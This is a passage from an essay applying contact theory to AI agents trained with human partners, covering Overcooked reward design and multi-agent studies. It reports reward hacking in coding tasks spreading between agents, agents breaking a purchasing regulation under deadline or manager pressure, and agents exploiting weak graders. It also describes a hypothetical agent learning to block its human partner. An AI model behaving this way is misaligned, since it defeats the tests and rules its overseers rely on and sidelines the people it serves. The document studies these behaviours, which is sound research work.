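Every production line included both close-coordination and looser jobs. Lines with mixed teams in the close-coordination jobs produced about 5 percent less over the four months than lines with mixed teams in the looser jobs. The difference shrank from more than 20 percent at first to less than 1 percent by the end. Supervisors' daily ratings suggested that the loss came from the mixed close-coordination teams, while mixing had little effect in the looser jobs.

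Attitudes improved in the same jobs where output had suffered. The table compares Hindus in mixed teams with Hindus in all-Hindu teams, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Attitude of Hindu workers | Effect of mixing in close-coordination jobs | Effect of mixing in looser jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable taking orders from Muslims | +17 | +2 |
| Comfortable communicating with Muslims | +18 | −8 |
| Willing to join a mixed team in future | +17 | +2 |

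The effects in the looser jobs are all small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two types of job is clear for communication but less certain for the other two attitudes. Ghosh could not estimate an effect on Muslims because they were always in mixed teams. The answers came from phone interviews soon after the experiment, so they don't show whether the change lasted. Close-coordination jobs also involve more contact per hour, so it is hard to separate the effect of needing a coworker from that of spending more time dealing with him.

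Ghosh's explanation is that many Hindus had little experience working with Muslims and expected them to put in less effort. On a conveyor belt, hard work is partly wasted if the next man doesn't keep up, so these Hindus held back. Muslim workers, who were used to mixed teams, worked hard anyway and gave up some of their breaks for Hindu teammates. Output rose, and the Hindus gradually revised their expectations. Ghosh also found that mixed teams lost little or no output if their Hindu members had worked with Muslims before, which supports this account.

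After the first few weeks at the bakery, mixing would have looked like a mistake, and a developer who compares agents too early could be misled in the same way. The experiment also suggests that developers cannot tell from a rising team score who adapted. If people learn to put up with an agent's habits, the score will improve even though the agent treats them no better.

### Whether the agent can do the task alone

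In training, a shared reward creates a common goal. Whether the agent also has to cooperate depends on what it can achieve without its partner:

benefit of cooperating = team reward when both contribute − team reward when the agent does everything

In Sherif's tasks the last term was zero, because neither group could succeed alone. Some Overcooked kitchens also require cooperation, while others don't. In Cramped Room, either cook can carry out every step of making onion soup. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, and each needs things that only the other can reach.

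These invented numbers show what a shared reward would teach an agent in each case:

| Kitchen and partner | Soups if the agent does everything | Soups if both contribute | Benefit of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open kitchen, quick partner | 8 | 11 | +3 |
| Open kitchen, slow partner | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Divided kitchen, slow partner | 0 | 4 | +4 |

In an open kitchen with a slow partner, an agent that waits for the partner to bring plates makes one fewer soup, so training favors fetching the plates itself. If the partner keeps getting in the way, training also favors blocking them, perhaps by standing where they want to go. Both receive the same reward for each soup, so by this measure a partner who is shut out of the kitchen for the whole game is better off because more soups are made.

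The counter makes this impossible. The agent has to pass things across and wait, and it gets more reward if it learns to do so in a way the partner can follow. But a divided kitchen also makes the agent's reward depend heavily on the partner's speed. Output recovered at the bakery, but a person who is permanently slower than the agent may not catch up, in which case the agent would learn that working with people brings little reward.

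A developer could test the effect of interdependence by training one copy of an agent in open kitchens and another in divided kitchens, with the same partners and shared reward. Both copies would then play in a new open kitchen with humans and with AI partners that move as slowly as the humans. If the copy from the divided kitchens helped both kinds of partner more than the other copy did, it would have learned a general habit of cooperation. If the gap between its treatment of humans and AI partners was also smaller, that would be closer to what contact theory predicts. Nobody appears to have run this test.

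### Dividing the credit

A shared reward depends on the team's result, regardless of who produced it. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes an Overcooked study that recorded who delivered each dish. People playing with an AI tended to take over the deliveries and leave the onions to the AI, with no visible effect on the team's score. Training an agent on the score alone would give it no incentive to accommodate this preference.

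Developers can divide the credit in other ways:

| What the agent earns reward for | How it can earn more | What this means for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Soups the team delivers | Raise the total, alone if that is faster | The human matters when the agent needs help |
| Soups the agent delivers itself | Get to the plates first | The human becomes a rival |
| Soups the team delivers, minus those the human would have delivered alone | Raise the total | Same as with a shared reward |
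| Soups the human delivers | Prepare everything and leave the last step to the human | The human gets a role, wanted or not |

The subtraction in the third row is called a difference reward. If the team delivers six soups and the human would have delivered two alone, the agent's credit is four. In a large team, this helps an agent learn faster because it filters out much of what the others did. It doesn't change which actions are best, because the agent can't affect how many soups the human would have delivered alone, so one more soup for the team still earns the agent one more point.

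Rewarding the agent for its own deliveries makes it compete with its human teammate, like the opponents in the cricket experiment. Rewarding it only for the human's deliveries avoids this, but the agent would then leave the plates to the human even if that person would rather chop onions.

### From copies to varied partners

Overcooked became a standard test of cooperation between humans and AI with *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Micah Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play, with copies of themselves as partners, and others with a model that imitated recorded human games. The self-play agents did very well with their copies, but significantly worse with the human model than the agents trained with it. The same pattern appeared less strongly in games with real people. The agents trained with the human model had an advantage mainly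 because they adapted to what the person was doing. A planning algorithm that used a model of its partner had the same advantage only when that model was exactly right.

In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind showed that training with varied partners could replace training on human data. They introduced the method Zhang and colleagues later used, in which a new agent trains with saved copies of self-play agents at different skill levels. Their agent scored higher with people than agents trained with earlier methods, and people preferred playing with it.

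Later researchers tried to make the partners differ in more useful ways. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) searched for conventions that clash, such as moving clockwise or counterclockwise around a ring-shaped kitchen, and trained an agent to cope with several of them. In a test with 25 people, that agent was the only one of four to beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

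The early agents were more fragile than one would expect from their scores. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports on people playing with the agents that Carroll's team had published, including one trained with the human model. Even in Cramped Room, a person could disrupt the agents by leaving plates on several counters. The agents then sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they could have done every remaining step themselves.

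This history supports a modest version of the contact idea. Agents that have met a wider range of partners usually work better with people they have never met. But the experiments measured skill, and an agent can become more skillful with humans without becoming more willing to help them.

### A useful partner whose wishes don't count

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows a weakness in Strouse's method with the example of a human cook who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, which takes more steps. The practice partners were all trained to maximize the score, so they all made onion soup. An agent trained with them spoiled the human's plan.

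The proposed remedy is to add practice partners with different preferences, including some that lower the score. An agent that has often played with tomato lovers can learn that going along with them earns more than getting in their way. It would accommodate the preference only because it affects what the partner does, so a person who would like tomato soup but politely gives in would still make onion soup.

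To make the wish itself count, the developer has to include it in the reward:

agent's reward = team result + λ × partner's satisfaction

Here λ is the weight the developer gives to the partner's satisfaction, which we can measure on a scale from 0 to 1. When λ is zero, the agent has a shared reward. If making tomato soup means the team makes two fewer soups overall but raises the partner's satisfaction from 0 to 1, the agent should agree to it only if λ is greater than two soups. To use this formula, the agent needs a way to find out how satisfied its partner is.

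Some systems account only for the time they take from the human. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents choose between endorsing another agent's answer, writing a new one and asking a human expert. Correct answers earn reward, and asking the expert carries the largest penalty. As in the travel-booking example, an agent should ask only when the value of the answer exceeds the penalty for asking.

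The system also trains on each answer the expert gives, so the agents should need the expert less often over time. The interdependence that seemed to help at the bakery would gradually disappear.

### Recent tests with people

Researchers have continued to widen the range of practice partners. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. In tests with people, it coordinated better than the alternatives, including an agent trained with Strouse's method.

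In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), an agent practiced with a range of partners that played imperfectly, then played one-minute games of Overcooked with 40 people. The practice carried over to human partners. The researchers also counted collisions per delivery and asked people how smoothly the game had gone, which reveals more about the partner's experience than a score does. Scores with humans were generally lower than scores with AI partners. The researchers attribute this to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played, so the lower scores are not evidence that the agent treats humans worse than AI partners.

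Other recent studies use settings that would suit a test of contact theory:

- In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), people played four-minute games, much longer than usual, and then rated their trust in the agent, their satisfaction and their workload.
- *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) included teams of two humans and one AI.
- The burrito kitchen in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) showed people only part of the scene, so they had to cooperate without seeing everything that mattered.

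All these studies tested agents after training. A long game gives partners time to adjust to each other, as the bakery workers did, but an agent with fixed parameters can adjust only within the limits of what it learned in training.

### Simulated personalities and a reward for consideration

*CollabBench* (2026) comes closer to rewarding an agent for how it treats its partner. Researchers at East China Normal University and Tencent trained a language model to play two cooperative games with simulated people. In one, the partners search a house for objects and bring them to a given place. The other is Overcooked with messaging added.

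To create the simulated people, the researchers first gave each character a low, medium or high level of each of the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. Several language models then played the games as these characters. The researchers grouped similar stretches of play and had a model summarize the personality, reasoning and actions in each group as a profile. Another model checked whether characters in new games behaved consistently with their profiles. For instance, a character who avoids communication should not keep sending messages. Experts reviewed the profiles that scored best.

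The personalities made cooperation harder. Compared with the standard games, teams needed 9.3 percent more steps to finish the household tasks and scored 23.1 percent lower in Overcooked. Hesitant partners and those who avoided communication tended to do worst.

The training reward has two parts. An efficiency reward at the end of the game depends on the team's result. An affective reward after every step gives credit for a valid response, for sending a message, and for how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic a language model judges the agent to be toward that particular partner. The training algorithm compares several attempts at a task and combines the two parts:

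advantage of a step = how much better the whole game went than the other attempts + ω × how much better the step was for the partner

The weight ω has the same role as λ in the tomato example, but with a language model's judgment in place of the partner's own. Rewarding messages alone would encourage chatter, so the language model also assesses their quality.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and compared it with its untrained version and with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. The figures below average the two positions an agent can take in each game:

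| Measure | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to finish a household task (fewer is better) | 87 | 68 | 65 |
| Overcooked score | 86 | 101 | 136 |
| Helpfulness, household tasks | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Trustworthiness, household tasks | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Empathy, household tasks | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

After training, the small model seemed about as empathetic as GPT-5.2 but only about half as helpful, perhaps because an encouraging tone is easier to learn than useful help.

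These scores probably overstate how well the training would generalize. DeepSeek-V3.1, another language model, both played the simulated partners and rated how well the agent treated them, so the agent may have learned behavior that this particular model rates highly. In the household game, the personalities used in training were slight variations of those used in the test. The Overcooked test used the same five scenarios as the training.

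The researchers also trained one version without the affective reward and another with ordinary self-play instead of the varied personalities. Both became much more efficient, but they gradually stopped communicating and played as if they were alone, as we would expect from the case of the open kitchen with a slow partner. The result also suggests that the agent needed varied partners in addition to the affective reward.

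Fifteen people then each did a household task with the untrained model, the version trained without the affective reward, and the fully trained version. Both trained versions needed significantly fewer steps than the untrained model. People rated the fully trained version higher for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy, and described the one without the affective reward as efficient but cold. The sample was small and young, averaging about 22 years old, but these ratings matter because they don't depend on DeepSeek's judgment.

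The cold version helped people finish quickly, as it was rewarded for doing, but because its reward depended only on the team's result, it had no incentive to treat them better. The affective reward made the agent more pleasant to work with, but an agent can be pleasant without giving weight to what people want. In these games, the agent and its partner were always after the same objects or the same soup. A harder test would give the human a preference that lowers the score, such as wanting tomato soup, and check whether the agent helps cook it or sends a sympathetic message and makes onion soup anyway.

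## Authority, rules and the example set by other agents

Allport's fourth condition, support from authorities, law or custom, covers both official rules and informal customs, which can conflict. A school may have an official policy of mixed classes while its pupils keep to separate tables at lunch, and a new pupil will learn from both. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) similarly distinguishes two influences on populations of language-model agents: explicit rules, which are precise but rigid, and unwritten norms, which members of a group enforce through approval, reputation and their choice of whom to deal with.

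In training, official support comes from a written specification of how a model should behave and the graders that apply it. Custom is what an agent sees other agents do. Contact programs for people that had only official support did about as well as those that met several of Allport's conditions, but recent experiments suggest that AI agents can follow a bad example instead of a written rule.

### Written rules and their graders

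Anthropic trains its Claude models using a long specification called *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is built around a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this chain determines which instructions apply in a given situation. A specification could put humans in charge, which makes status unequal, and still require an agent to treat human and AI partners alike when they behave alike.

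Such a rule affects training only if it affects the agent's reward. OpenAI uses an automated grader, a language model whose instructions include the Model Spec, to test how well its models follow that document. A developer could use a similar grader to calculate part of an agent's reward. But a grader that reads one episode at a time cannot detect a gap in how the agent treats humans and AIs. If the agent ignores a human's suggestion, the suggestion may have been bad. The grader would need pairs of episodes in which a human and an AI made the same suggestion.

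Graders also make mistakes, and agents learn to exploit them during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak grader, which agreed with a reference panel on 76 to 82 percent of judgments, with a strong one that agreed on 92 percent. When the weak grader supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then leveled off. The strong grader reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Training with a grader that mistakes politeness for consideration would therefore teach an agent to be polite but not necessarily considerate.

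Models only partly follow their specifications. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

### When a rule meets a manager

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested whether AI agents follow a rule when other people in an organization want something else. Twelve language models each played a company's purchasing assistant. Their instructions included an environmental regulation on large purchases, and vendors with the right certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the regulation said it "requires" certified vendors and no fine was mentioned, ten of the twelve models always complied.

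The researchers then used a milder wording and added competing signals. When a manager had given the assistant permission to choose any vendor, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. A cost-cutting policy from the board reduced compliance even more reliably. News of what had happened to others also affected compliance. With a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time, but 92 percent when told that another company had been fined. That news also made a fine seem more likely, so the increase wasn't purely a response to the other company's example.

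An urgent deadline was the most effective pressure. With the milder wording and a small fine, it reduced every model's compliance to 9 percent or less. This matters for mixed teams because people are usually the slower partners, so a deadline is a likely reason to leave them out. However, these rules were only text in the models' instructions. Rewarding an agent over many episodes for following a rule may make its compliance more durable.

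### Ten rounds of sharing points

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Yujiao Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on custom. Chen placed eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between two others, one from its own group and one from the other. The agents involved in a decision received a log of it that included everyone's group. Afterward, each agent made a series of one-shot decisions, with no memory of the previous one. The main experiment covered 15 OpenAI models, and Chen repeated the most important tests with three Claude models.

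The one-shot decisions differed in one respect at a time, so Chen could separate the effect of a group's name from that of shared experience:

favoritism = points given to a member of the agent's own group − points given to a member of the other group

label effect = favoritism with labels but no history − favoritism with neither

history effect = favoritism with labels and history − favoritism with labels but no history

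The experiment had two versions. In one, the agent had to give away all ten points and received nothing either way. In the other, it could keep points for itself, so giving more away left it with fewer.

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
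| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Twelve OpenAI models showed a large label effect when they could not keep any points themselves. Their median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 once they could. To find out why, Chen changed the prompt one phrase at a time. With the original wording, more than half of the decisions gave all ten points to one side. Removing the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut that share to 25 percent, and adding the option to keep points cut it to zero. Chen argues that a model acts out its group membership when it has nothing to lose by choosing between two groups, and mostly stops doing so when favoring a group means giving something up.

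However, part of the drop is arithmetic, because an agent that keeps four of its ten points can favor its own group by at most six. The history effect has the same problem, since agents with a history kept fewer points. If an agent keeps six points and splits the rest 3 to 1, its favoritism is 2. If it later keeps nothing and splits all ten points in the same proportion, its favoritism rises to 5, although it is no more partial.

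The version that required no sacrifice also resembles the simulation by Wang and colleagues, in which agents stopped favoring their own group when told that the other group was human. Those agents gave up nothing by being fair, so they may not treat humans as fairly when they have to give something up, as they often would in a shared task.

### Agents copy the custom they observe

In a test that does not depend on how many points the agents kept, Chen next replaced the ten real rounds with invented logs, so that agents from the same model saw different customs. In one log, each group favored itself. In another, everybody split the points evenly. In a third, the agent's own group favored the other group. The fourth was like the first, except that one member of the agent's group had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. The agent then had to choose between those two.

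| Model | Groups favored themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other | Stingy member, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

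The agents showed almost no favoritism toward their own group after an even-handed history. When their own group had favored the other side in the history, the agents did the same in every model. An agent with a fixed preference for its own group would not behave this way, so Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to what they had observed.

An individual's reputation could override the custom. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest favored the member of their group. This is encouraging for mixed populations because it suggests a capable agent can recognize a reliable human even when the custom is to neglect humans. But the agent needs a record of that person's conduct, which it won't have for a stranger.

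The agents relied on the label when dealing with strangers. When one newcomer from each group joined, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models applied their learned favoritism to the newcomers. In GPT-4.1 mini, history added about 3.5 points of favoritism between agents it had never dealt with. When Chen hid the labels and gave familiar agents new names, favoritism almost disappeared. A custom of neglecting humans could therefore spread to people an agent has never met, if it knows they are human.

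GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 seemed fair in the real rounds. Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But both showed strong favoritism after reading a log in which groups favored themselves. They had been fair earlier because they started out fair and then had only fair behavior to copy. A test that places such a model among its own copies would miss this vulnerability.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, barely copied favoritism toward its own group but did copy generosity toward the other group. Something in the model, perhaps its training, limited which customs it would follow. If an agent were this selective about which customs it copied when dealing with humans, bad examples would do little harm and good ones would still help.

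### A public reprimand

Chen also tested how an agent's tie to its group can recover after mistreatment. Over five invented rounds, two members of the agent's own group targeted it while the others went along. Then, depending on the condition, the two apologized, they returned the points they had taken, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened.

Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, GPT-5.6 Terra's favoritism toward the group was 2.3 points if nothing had been done about it, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. The reprimand worked best in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The more capable models regained their trust in the group but still gave the two offenders almost nothing.

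Groups can also weaken a standard by excusing those who break it. When a member had cheated in a tournament, agents from most models would give up a point to disavow the cheater publicly. Agents from three models disavowed the cheater much less often when the rest of the group excused the cheating. This suggests that a mixed population should include AI partners that object when another AI ignores or exploits a human. The analogy is loose, though, because Chen's reprimand defended a member of the agent's own group, not an outsider.

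Every participant in these experiments was an AI agent. The agents' parameters never changed. They acted on a history they had read, and without it they would have behaved as before. In the smaller models, the effect also depended on the prompt's wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the history effect disappeared in GPT-4.1 mini, so Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for nine more capable models.

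### How cheating spreads

Common practice among agents can also override an explicit rule. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could submit honest code that failed, report the problem, or cheat.

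When Vaid tested agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record showing which earlier submissions had been accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Every agent had the same rule in its instructions, so the difference came from the teammate's example and its apparent approval.

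To separate the two, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96 percent copied it when the record marked it as accepted. When the record added that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheater, 68 percent copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Approval made copying more likely, but many agents copied without it.

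One reason may be that the cheat showed the agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Contact differs because an agent doesn't need to be shown how to ignore a person. An agent could still take a bad example as a sign that ignoring people is acceptable, but the 94 percent figure probably overstates how readily agents would copy it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. No cheating was marked as accepted. Cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Where honest agents gave warnings, these kept the final rate of cheating to 12 percent. The timing of a warning mattered in teams, where 20 percent of agents cheated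 after a warning if the earlier cheat was unmarked, compared with 82 percent if the record showed it as accepted.

As in Chen's experiments, the change was in the agents' context, and the habit did not always carry over to a new problem. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

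Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing a cheat accepted, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that an earlier Claude model was among the most easily influenced. They trained small models, which learned to trick the testing software, then showed their code to other models. After seeing ten examples from one of these small models, Claude Opus 4.7 used such tricks in 85 percent of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1 percent. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that resists one bad example will resist another.

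Real incidents are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviews a case in which agents used a message board to share ways to cheat. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the posts may have encouraged agents already inclined to do so.

### Would an AI majority set the custom?

These results suggest a risk for mixed training populations. Suppose 90 percent of the partners are AIs, partners meet at random, and an agent can watch the others. When it sees a human dealing with a partner, that partner will be an AI nine times out of ten. If the AIs usually ignore human suggestions, the agent will see this as normal, even if the few humans treat one another well.

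This can happen only if the agent sees how others treat humans. In the usual Overcooked procedure, an agent has one partner at a time and never watches another AI work with a person. The risk arises in larger teams, or where agents share records and messages.

It is also unclear whether the majority would prevail. The best evidence comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, who mixed real people with AI agents. Over 40 rounds, participants met random, anonymous partners and tried to describe the same abstract shape in similar words. The researchers varied the share of agents:

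| Share of agents | Final agreement, compared with all-human groups | Who adapted more |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher | Agents, though the difference could be chance |
| 33.3% | 23% lower | Humans |
| 50% | 15% lower | Humans |
| 75% | About 4% higher | Humans |

When agents were a small minority, the groups settled on comparing the shapes to familiar things, such as a sitting rabbit, but when agents were a large majority, the groups mostly described the shapes in terms of triangles and squares. Even when agents made up only one third of the group, they contributed 61 percent of the final vocabulary, because they started with similar wording and changed it less than people did. This suggests that a varied set of AI partners would have less influence than many copies of one model. However, the custom in this study was a way of describing a shape, and people may be more willing to give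 up a word than to accept unfair treatment.

People can struggle to establish a custom with an AI agent even in pairs. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had partners describe abstract figures for each other to identify. Accuracy rose from 81 to 93 percent in human pairs and from 56 to 99 percent in pairs of GPT-5 agents, but only from 54 to about 70 percent in mixed pairs. In the mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that the AI then failed to adopt.

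A small minority can sometimes overturn an established convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, let agents agree on an arbitrary name, then added agents that always used a different one. The share of the population needed to change the convention ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the name. This share was smaller when the agents were more inclined toward the new name.

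De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, express this balance between majority and inclination as a formula. They repeatedly told agents what the others in their group thought and asked them to choose between two opinions. The probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

*P* = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second, β is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own inclination toward the first opinion. Tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and 1.

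We can apply the formula to fair treatment of humans, although the researchers studied opinions, not conduct. Suppose β is 2 and only 10 percent of agents treat humans fairly, so *m* is −0.8. If the agents are weakly inclined toward fairness (*h* = 0.2), each has about an 8 percent chance of acting fairly the next time, and the share acting fairly settles near 6 percent. If they are more strongly inclined (*h* = 0.5), the chance is 23 percent. If all of them reconsider at the same time in each round, the share then rises to 23 percent, then 46, then 85.

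So an AI majority is likely to set the custom when its members behave alike, other agents can see them, and those agents have no strong inclination of their own. A developer could change any of these conditions, and could also build human customs into agents without a human majority. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes how researchers extracted three principles from 3,456 recorded human interactions and built them into a language model. People working with the model scored 43 percent higher than pairs of humans did. The study tested coordination, so it isn't evidence that the model treated people more fairly than before.

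### From example to habit

An agent that follows a custom only while examples of it are in its context would stop once they were gone. Training on a mixed population can have a lasting effect only if the example set by others changes the agent's parameters. Reinforcement learning doesn't do this directly, because it strengthens actions that earn reward, whether or not anyone else performs them.

A bad example could still influence what the agent learns by changing what it tries. Suppose an agent on its own asks for a human's opinion in half of its episodes, but in only 5 percent when its AI teammates never ask. Over 1,000 episodes, it would ask 50 times instead of 500, and so have far fewer chances to learn that asking increases its reward. If ignoring the human led to the same reward, training on that reward would not correct the habit. A developer who trains the next model on transcripts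 of these episodes would pass the habit on more directly.

To test this, researchers could train copies of one agent in teams of three, each with another AI and a human. The other AI would follow a script, taking the human's suggestions seriously in half of the populations and ignoring them in the other half. The researchers would also vary how many different AIs play this role and how often a second human takes the AI's place. The agent's reward and the humans' instructions would stay the same. Because people may make fewer suggestions or stop altogether when an AI ignores them, the researchers should record how often people make suggestions, or script some of the suggestions.

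Afterward, each copy would work with new partners labeled "human" or "AI", all following the same script, and would have no record of the earlier episodes. If the copies that had watched an AI ignore people showed a larger treatment gap, the example would have become a habit. If the gap appeared only when the copies could see the old record, they would have been conforming, as Chen's and Vaid's agents did. Another set of copies could train with the same bad example and a grader that penalizes ignoring a useful suggestion from a human. This would test whether an official rule backed by reward can outweigh the custom.

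## From the partners met to people in general

A mixed training population can contain only a small sample of the people an agent will later work with. If training makes the agent fairer to that sample alone, almost nobody benefits. Contact is therefore a useful model only if its effects generalize from the partners met to others of the same group. The evidence that this happens in people is mixed. Many agents also practice with simulated people before meeting real ones, so the effects must carry over to real people too, a difficulty that human contact rarely has.

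### Acquaintances, strangers and other groups

In their 2006 review, Pettigrew and Tropp sorted 1,351 measurements of prejudice by whom they concerned:

| Whom the measurement concerned | Measurements | Correlation with contact | Approximate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people met, in the same situation | 152 | −.231 | 0.47σ |
| Out-group members in other situations | 17 | −.244 | 0.50σ |
| The whole out-group | 1,164 | −.213 | 0.44σ |
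| Out-groups that took no part in the contact | 18 | −.190 | 0.39σ |

The differences between the rows could be due to chance, and Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that the effects of contact "typically generalize to the entire outgroup". But the rows come largely from different studies, and two rows contain very few measurements. Most of the studies were also surveys, so people may like both their Turkish neighbor and Turks in general because they are tolerant, not because of the contact.

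Lowe made a cleaner comparison within experiments that measured both kinds of outcome. The effects of contact were 0.14 to 0.2σ smaller on outcomes about the wider group than on outcomes that included the people met. This difference is large, given that the average effect of contact alone is 0.08σ. However, it comes from only six experiments that isolate contact and six broader programs. The two kinds of outcome may also differ in other ways, such as how much effort they require.

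The difference was smaller in Clochard's review, which includes 29 outcomes about the people met and 180 about the whole out-group. The average effect was clearly positive for both and slightly larger for the people met. Clochard suggests this difference arises because meeting someone reveals more about that person than about their group.

So the benefits of contact probably extend to strangers, but they are smaller than for acquaintances, and nobody knows exactly how much smaller. Lowe's figure deserves the most weight because it comes from a comparison that holds the participants and the contact constant, though a few new experiments could change it.

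### Christians and Muslims on one soccer team

The best-known example of limited generalization comes from northern Iraq. In 2014 the Islamic State (ISIS) captured Mosul and drove about 100,000 Christians into Iraqi Kurdistan. Many believed their Muslim neighbors had helped the attackers. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa tested whether playing on the same team would improve relations.

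Mousa recruited 42 Christian amateur teams for two-month leagues and gave each team three extra players. A random draw decided whether a team in the experiment got Muslims or more Christians. The added Muslims and Christians were equally skilled, the league's rules gave them about the same playing time, and all the Muslim players had also fled ISIS. Local Christian leaders supported the leagues. The teams therefore largely met Allport's conditions.

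Christians with Muslim teammates behaved differently in matters connected to the league. They were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would join a mixed team next season, and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim to receive a sportsmanship award. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims at least once a week. Some of these changes extended to Muslims outside their own team. Players could not vote for a teammate for the award, and 15 percent of the mixed teams recruited Muslims from other teams or from the neighborhood.

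Mousa detected no effect on players' behavior away from the field. Players from mixed teams were no more likely to attend a dinner with Muslim players and their families, or to use an $8 voucher at a restaurant in Mosul. They were about as likely as other players to give a dollar to a charity that served both religions instead of a Christian organization. They felt no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbors, but they agreed more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary.

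Mousa offers several explanations. War may have left a distrust that two months of soccer could not undo, and Christians remain a vulnerable minority in Iraq. The outcomes also required different amounts of effort. Voting for an opponent takes a moment, but going to Mosul meant a 40-minute drive, so someone whose view of Muslims had improved a little might still have stayed at home. In an exploratory analysis, players on mixed teams that reached the final did behave more tolerantly toward Muslim strangers, so the effects of a very good experience may extend beyond teammates. This fits the earlier finding that white airmen liked a Black teammate better after the team had succeeded.

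Researchers can separate the effect of distance from the effect of how much people must give up by asking for the same behavior toward increasingly distant people. Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren had participants in Nigeria divide money with a classmate and then with a stranger, or in the reverse order. Lowe proposes a longer series: a teammate, another participant, a neighbor who took no part, and finally a member of the out-group in another country. This method is easy to use with an agent, because it can do the same task for the same reward with each new partner.

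### One partner or many

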